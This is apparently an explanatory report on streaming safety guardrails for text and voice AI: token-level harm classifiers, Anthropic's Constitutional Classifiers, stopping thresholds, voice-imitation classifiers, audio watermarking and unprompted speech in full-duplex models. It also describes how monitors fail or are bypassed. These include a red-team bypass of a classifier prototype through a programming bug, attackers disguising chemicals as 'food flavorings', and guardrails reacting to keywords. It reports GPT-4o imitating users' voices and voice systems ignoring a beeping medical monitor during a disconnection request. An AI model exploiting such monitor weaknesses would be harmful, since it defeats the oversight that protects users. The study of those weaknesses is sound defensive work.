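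$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p=q$. With one answer of each kind, the classifier learns to score the opening at 50%, although nothing in it is harmful.

A 50% forecast of harm is correct for the training set but much too high for a real service, because training sets contain far more harm than ordinary traffic does. In the set that Li and colleagues built, 44% of the answers are harmful.

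### What to teach a classifier about a beginning

Developers have tried several kinds of training label. Suppose an answer reads "Open a window and wet the tiles. Then mix bleach with vinegar," and labellers count the advice as harmful. The table shows what each kind of label would teach a classifier about this answer.

| Kind of label | After "wet the tiles." | After "Then mix bleach with" | After "vinegar." |
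|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the whole answer, copied to every token | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| Main words of each harmful sentence | Harmless | "Mix" and "bleach" harmful, "with" harmless | "Vinegar" harmful |
| First unsafe token and everything after it | Safe | Probably safe | Unsafe |
| Average harm of sampled continuations | Near 0 | The share of continuations that name something dangerous | Near 1 |
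| One label per completed sentence | Safe | None yet | Unsafe |

Li and colleagues trained their Streaming Content Monitor on FineHarm, a set of 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers with labels on the main words. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and software then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful. This method is crude, but two subtler ones that the researchers tried gave worse labels. During training, a second scorer judges the whole answer, and training penalizes the classifier if the answer looks harmful but none of its words do. The penalty is meant to help the word scores reflect where an answer is heading.

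The monitor stops an answer once it has flagged $k$ tokens. As $k$ increased from 1 towards 10, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. With the best setting, all three sizes of the monitor had a macro $F_1$ above 95 and needed, on average, only the first 18% of a harmful answer's tokens. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% of a typical one is about 75 words, or half a minute of speech.

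Other researchers measured much lower scores. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest version on three public collections of answers, where its $F_1$ for harmful answers averaged 74.5, compared with 97.2 on FineHarm. Some of that gap probably comes from disagreement over what counts as harmful, since the public collections follow different policies. But a developer's own traffic will also differ from FineHarm, so the lower figure is the better guide.

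Qwen3Guard-Stream is trained to detect where an answer becomes unsafe. To find that point, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, cut each harmful answer after every token and had several language models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate. Some models produce harmful continuations wherever the answer is cut, so another model then judged the text up to that token without guessing what would follow. The turning point is the earliest token flagged by both tests.

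Qwen3Guard-Stream labels each token as safe, controversial or unsafe, and it flags an answer after two bad tokens in a row. Its average $F_1$ is about two points below that of the version that reads whole answers. Zhao and colleagues also had people mark the sentence where the harm begins in each of 813 harmful answers, and the first flag fell inside that sentence in about 86% of them. Text in which a model reasons before answering was harder. In a test with 569 such examples, the classifier detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens only about 67% of the time.

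### Forecasting the rest of the answer

A classifier that waits for the turning point will, if it works perfectly, flag "vinegar" just as the model produces it. StreamGuard, the guardrail from Kavumba and colleagues, tries to act sooner by predicting what is likely to follow. For a request $x$ and the beginning $y_{\le t}$ of an answer, its training target is

$$\hat v_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}O\big(x,\;y_{\le t}\,\|\,\tilde y^{(m)}\big)$$

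Each $\tilde y^{(m)}$ is a continuation sampled from a language model, $\|$ joins it to the beginning, and $O$ is a guardrail's score, from 0 to 1, for the completed text. In the main experiments $M$ was 16, with four continuations from each of four models. If 4 of the 16 continuations of "Then mix bleach with" named vinegar or ammonia, and $O$ was 1 for those and 0 for the rest, the target would be 0.25. The sampling happens only during training, so it doesn't slow down the trained guardrail in use.

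StreamGuard's average $F_1$ on model outputs was 81.9, compared with 80.4 for the Qwen3Guard-Stream model of the same size. StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the 813 marked answers by the end of the sentence where the harm begins and missed 4.9%, compared with 89.9% and 7.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Both guardrails wrongly flagged about 4.5% of the tricky harmless answers, so StreamGuard didn't catch more harm simply by flagging more of everything.

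The improvement is modest and depends on how the developer combines the sampled continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues trained on the worst continuation instead of the average, the miss rate fell to 3.8% but the false positive rate rose to 6.8%. StreamGuard may also reproduce the mistakes of its judge, the whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard.

Wang and colleagues use forecasting only to double-check a flag. They found that the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model wrongly blocked an average of 28.4% of answers on four sets of sensitive but harmless material, and the largest blocked 11.4%. When the small model flags an answer in their system, FreoStream, a second check writes a short prediction of how the answer will continue and reasons about it. The system stops the answer only if the second check confirms the flag.

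Adding the second check lowered wrongful blocks to 7.2%, while the share of attacks that got through rose only slightly, from 12.0% to 12.5%. The second check can write up to 1,024 tokens, which takes time, and the answer keeps streaming until the check finishes. A voice product would therefore need a lead or a hold-back long enough to cover the wait.

### Checking one sentence at a time

SentGuard, from Yu and colleagues, holds each completed sentence in a small buffer and checks everything written so far while the model writes the next sentence. Only sentences that have passed reach the user.

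The "sentences" are short because the software splits the text at punctuation. The average test answer had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, or about ten tokens each. A check takes 36 milliseconds, which is less time than most models need to write another ten tokens. In simulations with writing speeds of 20 to 160 tokens a second, the checks added only the 36 milliseconds needed to check the last piece. At 320 tokens a second, they added about 100 milliseconds.

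Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on 62,000 full and partial conversations, with extra examples from around the sentence where an answer turns harmful. When they trained the same model on full conversations only, it flagged 61.3% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest, a public test set, within two sentences. Adding the partial conversations raised that to 88.7%.

Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences, and it flagged 7.4% of safe answers at some point before they ended. That false-alarm rate is far lower than the 45% for a whole-answer guardrail on one of those sets, but it would still mean interrupting about one safe answer in fourteen, which is a lot.

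### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers for the narrower job of stopping people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models generate the training conversations from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier learns to predict the label of the whole answer at every token, and the system stops the answer when the classifier's score passes a threshold.

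In an automated test using attacks of kinds not in the training data, the guarded model blocked more than 95%, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones. An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of traffic, so most of the later work went into making the system usable.

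Anthropic had paid outsiders to attack that prototype, and one of them seemed to have found a general way past it. The classifier had in fact flagged the harmful content, but a programming error then let through up to 128 more tokens, or nearly 100 words, which is more than enough for a dangerous set of instructions.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the successor, which evaluates the answer together with the question. This helps when an attacker has told the model to call chemicals "food flavorings", a term that looks harmless in the answer alone. The successor also has two stages. A *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers the model already computes as it writes, scores every conversation with almost no extra computation. When this score is high, a separate classifier also evaluates the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

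The researchers also changed the training to deal with shared openings. The new loss gives almost no weight to tokens that the probe considers harmless, so the probe can call a harmless opening harmless even if the answer ends badly. It penalises a confident alarm in a harmless conversation heavily. During training the score is an average over 16 tokens, which keeps a single odd word from causing a stop. (Averaging also slows the reaction. A model writing 80 tokens a second produces 16 in a fifth of a second, but at the pace of speech they take about five seconds.)

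In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges were flagged for refusal, so the system could tolerate very frequent false alarms from the first stage, which uses little compute.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to computation and refuses 87% less often than the original, based on the 0.38% figure from 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for a direct comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The reduction in computation is much clearer, since the new system needs 3.5% of the extra computation that the rebuilt one did. It also seems harder to break, with one serious weakness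 found in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000.

A developer who only receives a model's text through an online service can't build such a probe, because the probe needs the model's internal numbers. The other guardrails described here read text, so they can work with almost any text model.

### When to stop

A score becomes useful only with a rule for acting on it. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer will do harm if it continues. Stopping a harmless answer costs $C_{\text{stop}}$, and letting a harmful one continue costs $C_{\text{harm}}$. The expected cost of stopping is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{stop}}$ and the expected cost of continuing is $p\,C_{\text{harm}}$, so the system should stop when

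$$p\,C_{\text{harm}}>(1-p)\,C_{\text{stop}},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{harm}}+C_{\text{stop}}}$$

If a harmful answer is 50 times as bad as a wrongful stop, the system should stop an answer when its probability of being harmful exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. This means stopping many answers that would probably have been fine. The threshold rises to 9% at a ratio of 10 to 1 and falls to 0.1% at 1,000 to 1, so one product might reasonably use different thresholds for swearing and for weapons.

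Harm in this formula means only the harm that stopping can still prevent. Once the voice has said "vinegar", stopping prevents very little, and the system needs some other response.

The formula also works only if $p$ is a real probability, and a classifier's score usually isn't one. Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate on a training set in which 44% of answers are harmful, and a developer then uses it in a service where 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful. By Bayes' rule, the developer has to divide the odds given by each score by about 7,900. A score of 50% then means a real probability of about 0.013%, and only a score of about 99.4% would mean a real probability of 2%. This assumes that harmful and harmless answers in the service look like the ones in training, which they may not.

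StreamGuard's targets are forecasts, so they seem closer to what the formula requires, but they depend on which requests and models the developer samples from. They are also coarse, because if the true risk is 2%, a set of 16 continuations will contain no harmful one 72% of the time. A classifier can average out this error over many similar beginnings, but it would need a lot of them to distinguish a 2% risk from a 1% risk.

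Sharma and colleagues avoided the problem by directly limiting false positives. They chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while adding at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. They allowed up to 5% for single questions and for a set of deliberately tricky harmless ones. These limits don't establish whether a given stop is worthwhile, but a developer can measure false positives without knowing how common harm is.

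### How false alarms add up

A guardrail that watches a streamed answer checks it many times, and one wrong flag is enough to stop it. If each check has a false positive rate $f$ and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If $f$ is 0.1%, a 20-sentence answer checked once per sentence has a 2% chance of a false alarm, and a 400-token answer checked once per token has a 33% chance.

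The errors are correlated because consecutive checks read almost the same text. A harmless answer that contains the word "overdose" might set off thirty flags in a row, while an answer about train times sets off none. The real false positive rate for a 400-token answer should therefore lie between 0.1% and 33%, and a developer can find it only by counting how many harmless answers receive at least one flag. Yu and colleagues count this way, which is why their false positive rates look high compared with those of guardrails that check each answer once.

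The same clustering weakens the rule that requires two flags in a row. If errors were independent, that rule would cut the 33% to about 0.04%. But the word that caused the first false flag is still in the text when the next token is checked, so the rule removes only the false flags that last a single token.

As the earlier example with StreamGuard showed, most flags are mistakes when harm is rare. The stopping threshold can show whether such a guardrail is still worth using. Take one with 95% recall that wrongly stops 2% of harmless answers, in a service where 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million answers:

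| | Number | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless answers | 999,900 | about 20,000 |

About 1 stop in 210 is justified, so the probability of harm after a flag is about 0.5%. If a harmful answer is 50 times as bad as a wrongful stop, stopping is worthwhile only when that probability is above 2%. Under that assumption, the guardrail does more damage than it prevents. It would be worth using only if a harmful answer were more than 210 times as bad as a wrongful stop, or if the false positive rate fell below about 0.5%.

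These rates are close to those of the Streaming Content Monitor. On FineHarm, its largest version caught 97.2% of harmful answers and flagged 2.3% of harmless ones, and 97% of its flags were correct. If those two rates stayed the same but only 1 answer in 10,000 were harmful, about 0.4% of its flags would be correct.

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and it will vary a lot between products. A service for teenagers in distress could have a much higher rate, so the same guardrail might be well worth using there despite its mistakes.

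Anthropic's 0.05% looks far better. At that rate, a guardrail would stop about 500 in a million answers, and if 95 of those stops were justified, that would be nearly one in five. The real share could be lower, because help with weapons of mass destruction is probably much rarer than 1 answer in 10,000. Keeping the false positive rate this low would be harder for a guardrail that also covered self-harm, fraud and hate speech, because each of those subjects has its own harmless content that resembles the harmful kind.

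### What one more sentence buys

The threshold formula compares stopping now with never stopping, but a guardrail can also wait for another sentence and check again. This table shows the share of harmful answers that SentGuard had flagged after one, two, four and six sentences in tests by Yu and colleagues. StreamSafe is their own test set, and the others are public.

| Test set | 1 sentence | 2 sentences | 4 sentences | 6 sentences |
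|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamSafe | 54.6% | 89.8% | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| BeaverTails | 76.3% | 83.5% | 89.7% | 93.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 83.5% | 88.7% | 92.6% | 94.4% |
| XSTest | 89.7% | 92.3% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Safe-RLHF | 96.4% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

Adding the second sentence raised detection by 35 percentage points on StreamSafe but by only two on Safe-RLHF, because the first sentence was nearly always enough there. StreamSafe includes the reasoning that a model writes before its reply, which might explain why the first sentence is less useful for detection in that dataset.

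Whether to wait for more evidence depends on what the user hears in the meantime. Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being harmful, and letting the harm happen is 50 times as bad as stopping a harmless answer. Stopping now has an expected loss of 0.95, measured in wrongful stops. Now suppose the system can release one more sentence before a perfect check, and a harmful answer has a 10% chance of doing its damage in that sentence. Waiting has an expected loss of $0.05\times0.1\times50=0.25$, so it is the better choice even though 5% is above the threshold for stopping. If a harmful answer were certain to do its damage in the next sentence, the expected loss from waiting would be 2.5, and the system should stop at once.

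With a hold-back, the only drawback of waiting is delay. The delay is small in a voice system that generates text well ahead of its speech, but a model like Moshi would have to stay silent for about three seconds to give a checker the same evidence.

### What the tests leave out

Most of the published figures are of little use for judging answers like the one about bathroom tiles, which start well and turn harmful later. The Streaming Content Monitor caught about half of the harmful answers in the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% in the first 30%. These early detections lower the average detection point to 18% of an answer's tokens, but nearly a fifth of the answers took longer than 30%, and in the worst case the flag came at the end. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a newer guardrail, reports that 86.3% of the unsafe answers the guardrail detects are flagged within the first 10%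 of their tokens, a figure that excludes the unsafe answers it misses.

The 813 marked answers have a similar weakness. Kavumba and colleagues note that in 91% of them the harm begins in the first sentence. Only about 73 turn harmful later, so a guardrail could miss all of those and still catch 91% of the set.

An early flag doesn't always mean that a guardrail has predicted the rest of an answer, either. Fang and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 answers and found that Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to flag answers before that token. The researchers suspect that both guardrails react to keywords. Accurate prediction would also produce early flags, so timing on harmful answers alone can't show which explanation is right. The wrongful blocks that Wang and colleagues measured on sensitive but harmless answers are better evidence for the keyword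 explanation, at least for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

The training data also has very few dangerous answers to innocent questions. Of the 12,837 harmful answers in FineHarm, only 160 came from harmless prompts. Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations only for unsafe prompts, because the unsafe answers in their data came from those. This makes sense for catching people trying to misuse a model. But a classifier trained this way may learn to rely heavily on the question, and nothing in an innocent question about limescale suggests that the answer will be dangerous.

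Guardrails barely cover factual errors. Qwen3Guard's categories include violence, illegal acts, sexual content, self-harm, political topics and copyright, but it has no category for false statements. Advice to mix bleach with vinegar is a mistake about cleaning and doesn't fit any of those categories well. Anthropic even gives explaining the properties of household chemicals as an example of permitted content. A wrong dose of medicine can read exactly like the right one, so a guardrail that checks only the wording would have to let both through.

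## Checking live speech

The guardrails described so far check text, but a voice product delivers sound. A developer can transcribe the sound and run the same guardrails on the transcript. This works when the danger is in the words, as with bad cleaning advice, but it misses dangers in the voice itself. For example, if a bank's telephone assistant starts speaking in the customer's own voice, the transcript may look normal.

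### What a transcript leaves out

Transcribing speech before checking it adds a delay. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) reports that a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, takes 180 to 220 milliseconds to produce a transcript, and a text classifier takes another 50 to 100 to judge it. At 150 words a minute, the listener hears less than one extra word during that delay.

Transcription also adds mistakes. According to *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, recognisers typically get 8–12% of words wrong in noisy speech. If each word had an independent 10% chance of error, "bleach" and "vinegar" would both be transcribed correctly only 81% of the time. Errors should be rarer in the assistant's speech than in the user's, because the assistant's audio has no background noise. But a single error can matter a lot, for example if "transfer 1000" becomes "transfer 100".

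The biggest loss in a transcript is sound other than the speaker's words. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, built 183 telephone scenarios in which the caller's words stay the same and the sound around them changes. Whisper's transcripts left out 35 of 36 second voices, such as someone coaching the caller, and 11 of 13 background sounds. Most of the speech was synthetic, so the rates may differ for real callers, but a recogniser trained to transcribe words is unlikely to record sounds such as a beeping machine.

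In one scenario, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected on Friday while a medical monitor beeps in the background. Utility rules require the company to put the disconnection on hold. All four leading voice systems identified the beeping when Mangla asked about it, but three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the hold.

So giving a model the audio helps less than one might expect. Overall, 28 systems that hear the caller directly carried out the routine request in 41% of the calls where the sound required a more protective response, compared with 58% for a pipeline that read only the transcript. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise the score of the four leading systems by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while perfect decisions would raise it by 0.28.

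### The voice classifier in GPT-4o

The best-documented check on generated sound dates from August 2024. While testing GPT-4o, OpenAI found rare cases in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice in its answers. One network handled both sides of the conversation, so the user's voice was presumably part of the audio it was continuing.

OpenAI trained the model to keep to the voice in a sample supplied with its instructions, and allowed only preset voices made with actors. It added a separate classifier that checked the output during generation and blocked it if the voice didn't match the chosen one. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier had a recall of 1.0 in every language. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages.

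Detecting the wrong voice is easier than recognising harmful advice. The classifier compares the sound with one known voice, so its result doesn't depend on how the sentence ends. However, because it needs enough sound to recognise a speaker, the user may briefly hear the wrong voice unless the system delays the audio.

It is hard to tell from the precision figures how often the classifier interrupted ordinary users, because OpenAI didn't publish the mix of recordings in the test. If half of them had the wrong voice, a precision of 0.96 would mean the classifier wrongly flagged about 1 normal recording in 24. If only 1% had the wrong voice, the rate would be about 1 in 2,400. OpenAI warned that the system might disconnect more non-English conversations than necessary.

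For most other harms, the company ran its existing moderation model on transcripts of what the user and GPT-4o said, and blocked output in some high-severity categories. It also built filters to detect music and, for an early limited release, told the model not to sing at all.

OpenAI also gave GPT-4o existing text safety tests in both typed and spoken form, a comparison that is missing for GPT-Live. The model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio, and avoided needless refusals 81% of the time in text and 82% in audio. Refusals learned from text therefore carried over well to speech. But the spoken requests came from a speech synthesiser, and OpenAI scored only the transcript of each reply, so an acceptable sentence in a threatening tone would have passed.

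GPT-Live also uses predefined voices, and OpenAI says it has safeguards against imitating a real person. The company hasn't said whether the 2024 classifier is one of these safeguards, and the GPT-Live system card gives no precision or recall for any voice check. When a developer uses a custom voice, a classifier can check that the model is speaking in that voice, but not whether the person it belongs to agreed to its use.

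### Judging words and sound together

Some speech is harmful only because of the combination of its content and the voice used. A product's rules may allow sexual content in an adult's voice, and certainly allow a story read in a child's voice, but they don't allow sexual content in a child's voice. Checking the transcript or the voice alone can't detect this combination.

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a guardrail that checks the sound and the words at the same time. One classifier scores the audio for sounds such as a child's voice, a celebrity's voice or gunfire. A recogniser transcribes the speech, and a small language model scores the text. The system then applies written rules, such as blocking the audio when the scores for "child's voice" and "sexual content" both exceed their thresholds. A developer can change a rule without retraining either model.

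On the researchers' own set of risky speech, AudioGuard judged both the sound and the content correctly in 83% of cases, compared with 36% for Gemini 3 and 29% for GPT-Audio. This gap probably overstates AudioGuard's advantage, because the researchers built the test around the same list of risks that they trained AudioGuard to recognise. On an outside test from Nvidia, AudioGuard scored 91% and Gemini 3 scored 90%.

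The published figures also conflict. Kang and colleagues report that AudioGuard got both the sound and the content right 89% of the time on a set of recordings from a commercial voice generator, but got the sound alone right only 79% of the time. That is impossible if both figures measure the same thing, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, though the design still seems sensible.

AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds to check each recording, compared with 2.5 seconds for GPT-Audio and 3.2 seconds for Gemini 3, although the researchers ran AudioGuard on their own machine and reached the other two over the internet. A speaker says three or four words in 1.4 seconds. That delay is fine for a system with a few seconds of finished audio in reserve, but too long for a model like Moshi, which has almost none.

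### Watermarks in generated speech

OpenAI says it has watermarked supported audio from GPT-Live since 31 July 2026. The watermark is a signal hidden in the sound that a matching detector can find later. OpenAI uses SynthID, a Google DeepMind system that it first adopted for images. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* mentions an earlier audio watermark in Voice Engine, the company's voice-generation system.

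Watermarking addresses a different problem from the voice classifier. It can help someone find out that a recording came from an OpenAI model, but it can't stop the model from saying anything. It also can't help someone during a phone call, because the detector works on uploaded files. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for the detector, gives a 60-second limit for audio and warns that a negative result doesn't rule out AI-generated speech. The watermark may have degraded, or the speech may come from an older model or another company's model.

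OpenAI doesn't explain how it marks live speech, but Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026), in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, describe a method that they tested on Moshi. At each frame $t$, the model has a score $\ell_t(i)$ for every possible sound token $i$. The watermark changes that score slightly before the model picks a token:

$$\ell'_t(i)=\ell_t(i)+\delta\,b_t\,g(i)$$

Here $b_t$ is $+1$ or $-1$ according to a secret key, $g(i)$ is a fixed value for each token, and $\delta$ sets the strength of the watermark. The model becomes slightly more likely to choose tokens with high values in frames where $b_t$ is $+1$, and tokens with low values in frames where it is $-1$. The detector turns a recording back into tokens and checks whether their values rise and fall with the key. The watermark is added as the model speaks, so the audio doesn't need to be held back.

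A watermark in speech tokens can be hard to detect because turning the sound back into tokens doesn't recover exactly the same ones. Lee and colleagues counted which tokens tend to replace each other and gave those tokens similar values, so that a replacement does little damage to the watermark. After they compressed and rebuilt Moshi's speech eight times, their detector still found the watermark in 80.7% of 600 answers, compared with 8.3% for an older method. The detection threshold flagged at most 1% of unmarked answers.

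The detector's main weakness was short answers. The signal grows roughly with the square root of the number of frames, so a 60-second recording gives about four times as strong a signal as a 4-second one. Of the 116 answers the detector missed, 72 lasted four seconds or less, and many replies in ordinary conversation are that short. Cropping a recording or changing its speed also removed most of the watermark. Lee and colleagues caution that a detection alone shouldn't count as proof of where a recording came from.

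### Conversation without turns

In a cascaded or turn-based system, the end of the user's turn is an obvious time to check the request. Full-duplex systems have no such fixed point. Défossez and colleagues, for example, deliberately left explicit speaker turns out of Moshi so that either side could talk at any time. The developer of such a system has to schedule checks another way, such as at every frame, word, sentence or pause.

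Frequent checks can detect problems sooner but, as with streamed text, create more opportunities for false alarms. A guardrail that checked every frame of a ten-minute conversation with Moshi would run 7,500 times.

The user can also change the meaning of something the guardrail has already approved. Suppose the assistant is explaining how to clean a floor with diluted bleach and says, "Now stir the bucket for a minute." That is fine until the user interrupts with "I put the vinegar in too." The guardrail therefore has to recheck approved words when new input arrives, including any that the system has generated but not yet spoken. Most input during an answer will be "mhm" or someone talking in the next room, and the guardrail shouldn't stop the answer for those.

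GPT-Live-1 offers developers optional turn detection, which gives them a point at which to run an ordinary check. But Xu and colleagues point out that even when someone seems to have stopped talking, the system may not have enough information to act on what they said. A person who pauses after "send two hundred pounds to Anna" may be about to add "no, wait".

The timing of a user's speech can also affect whether full-duplex models stay safe, as Roh, Chandran and colleagues (2026) found in *Duplex Jail*.

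### When the model speaks unprompted

A full-duplex model controls when it talks, so it can start when nobody has asked it anything. *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs* (Nishi, 2026) studied this in Moshi and PersonaPlex, Nvidia's model based on Moshi. Each model answered a request for a joke and then received five minutes of digital silence. Moshi started talking again in 12 of 40 runs (30%) and PersonaPlex in 11 of 40 (27.5%), typically after nearly three minutes.

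Input checks can't prevent this, because there is no new request to read. An output check has to keep running through the silence, or it may miss the first words.

There were two plausible explanations. The model might have a tiny chance of speaking at every frame, which eventually comes up, or something might suddenly make speech very likely. If $h_t$ is the probability that the model starts a word at frame $t$, its chance of having spoken before frame $T$ is

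$$C(T)=1-\prod_{t<T}(1-h_t)$$

One frame before each of the 23 unprompted starts, the probability was below one in two billion. On the next frame, 80 milliseconds later, it was at least 96%. A steady probability of about 1 in 10,500 per frame would have been enough to produce Moshi's 30% over five minutes, which is 3,750 frames.

Nishi concludes that the model causes this sudden jump itself by continuing to build on its own silent output. A common safeguard, which stops a model from picking unlikely tokens, doesn't help here because speech has become the likely choice. Blocking all speech after a long silence could cut off genuine answers, since Moshi went more than 18 seconds without producing a word during one of them.

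Nishi's solution is to test whether the user caused the speech. The system runs a second copy of the model in which the user's latest words are replaced by silence. When the model is about to speak, the system compares the next-token probabilities $p$ from the real conversation with the probabilities $q$ from the muted one:

$$D=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

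The system lets the model speak only when $D$ is large, meaning that the model is responding to the user rather than saying much the same thing it would have said without them.

Nishi tested this on 400 further runs per model, with faint microphone noise instead of perfect silence. Moshi spoke unprompted in 225 of its runs and PersonaPlex in 95. The check stopped all 320 unprompted starts and blocked only one of 800 genuine replies. The published figures, between 96.9% and 99.3%, are lower than these observed rates because they are lower confidence bounds.

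The comparison took less than 61 milliseconds in 95% of cases, so it fits within an 80-millisecond frame. With PersonaPlex, it can leave only about 20 milliseconds for everything else, including any check on the words.

The experiment used one spoken request and noise from one microphone, and it needed access to the models' internals, so it doesn't show how often GPT-Live does this. The check could also mistake a requested reply for an unprompted one. If a user says "Speak in ten seconds; ignore me until then" and carries on talking, muting the latest words leaves the original request in place, so the system might suppress the reply. The check also doesn't judge content, so harmful advice that answers the user would pass.

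### Text, audio or internal activations

A developer with full access to a speech model can check its internal text, its *activations* (the intermediate numbers it computes) or its finished audio.

| What the check reads | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal text | Existing text guardrails work, with no transcription | Leaves out voice and tone, and may not match the speech |
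| Audio | Covers what the listener actually hears | Has to wait for the sound, and thorough checks take over a second |
| Activations | Almost no added time | Needs access to the model, and evidence for speech is thin |

The easiest place to start is the model's internal text. According to *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026), many speech models keep a text stream to guide the sound, and some keep it a fixed number of frames ahead of the speech. Developers should test the text that the model writes while speaking, because the two models examined in that paper answered substantially less accurately with speech output on than when replying to the same recording in text only.

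The speech also has to match the text. *TELEVAL* (2025), a set of tests for Chinese voice models, compares each written answer with a transcript of the spoken one. The match was about 98% for GPT-4o Audio and above 90% for most of the 12 models, but 83% for one and 32% for the worst, Mimo-Audio-Instruct. Transcription errors account for some of the mismatch, and the worst model also had the lowest sound quality, so its speech may have been garbled rather than worded differently. Either way, checking its text would give little assurance about what a listener hears. Developers can measure the match before launch, then transcribe a sample of live calls to see whether it holds.

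Reading a model's activations to check its output looks promising for text models. Anthropic's probe already does this, and *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports $F_1$ scores of 83% to 99% on three test sets for small classifiers that read the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The classifiers add less than 0.2% to the model's size. But the paper's experiments covered only text and only that model.

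This may not carry over to sound. *SARSteer* (2025) describes attempts to make Qwen2-Audio refuse harmful spoken requests by shifting its activations in a "safer" direction. Directions calculated from speech didn't work, because harmful and harmless spoken questions didn't separate cleanly, so the researchers had to calculate the directions from text instead. But detecting harm is easier than steering a model away from it, and a trained classifier might find a difference that a simple average misses. Someone still needs to test such a classifier directly on speech activations.

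The most promising way to check tone may be to describe the sound in words. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) finds that audio models used as judges can recognise a speaker's tone, and can pick the right response when given the tone in writing, but fail when they judge the recording directly. Mangla found something similar with emotional calls where the instructions didn't state the relevant rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash acted correctly on 40% of these calls unaided, and on 83% when its prompt described the caller's voice and stated the rule. A text-only model with just the description reached 76%, while no unaided audio system did better than 57%.

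A guardrail could copy this by having a small audio classifier add a note such as "caller sounds frightened, second voice present" to the transcript. The improvement would probably be smaller than those figures suggest, because Mangla wrote the descriptions from the scenario's specification. When the models wrote their own descriptions, they often understated how upset the caller was.

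## Interrupting, redirecting and falling back

When a check flags something during a call, the user is already listening, so the system's response has to make sense to someone who has heard half a sentence. The check may also fail or finish too late, and then the system has to continue without a result. Even a reliable check will miss its deadline at some point in many long answers.

### What GPT-Live can do during a call

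OpenAI lists several actions that GPT-Live's safety system can take. The table puts them in order of severity.

| Action | What the user notices | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the next words | Perhaps nothing | The model may not follow the instruction |
| Stop the sentence | Sudden silence | The user keeps what they have heard |
| Play a spoken safety message | A fixed message | It sounds out of place after a false alarm |
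| Show help in text | A number or link | It only reaches someone looking at a screen |
| End the call | The voice is gone | The user is left alone |
| Restrict a repeat abuser | Worse service, or none | It can shut out someone wrongly flagged |

Steering means giving the model a new instruction while it talks. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server*, a guide for outside developers, describes how an application can read the transcript as it arrives and, when a check triggers, send an instruction of up to 500 tokens, for example to stop speaking, refuse briefly and wait. This can interrupt a sentence, but it relies on the model that just said something unsafe to comply. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* warns that when an application asks the model to greet a caller, the model may paraphrase, add words or say nothing. The acknowledgement the application receives doesn't prove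 that the model said anything.

To guarantee silence, the application has to stop the sound at the user's end and discard any queued audio. The interface's mute command mutes the caller's microphone and does not stop the model's audio. OpenAI recommends using a recorded clip when the exact wording matters, as it would for a helpline number.

OpenAI ends calls only in "higher-risk cases", which it doesn't define. Its automated monitors for biological and chemical risks can end a call, and the argument for this is strong because every further sentence might help someone build a weapon. For self-harm, OpenAI says it adapted ChatGPT's support flows for voice and offers vetted crisis helplines. It also says parents with linked accounts may be told about signs of danger in a teenager's conversations. It doesn't say whether the system ever ends a call with someone who has mentioned suicide.

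OpenAI publishes no figures for how fast these actions take effect or how often they occur. The closest figure is the 1.2 seconds GPT-Live took to stop speaking when interrupted in the freight calls, but a safety stop might be faster or slower.

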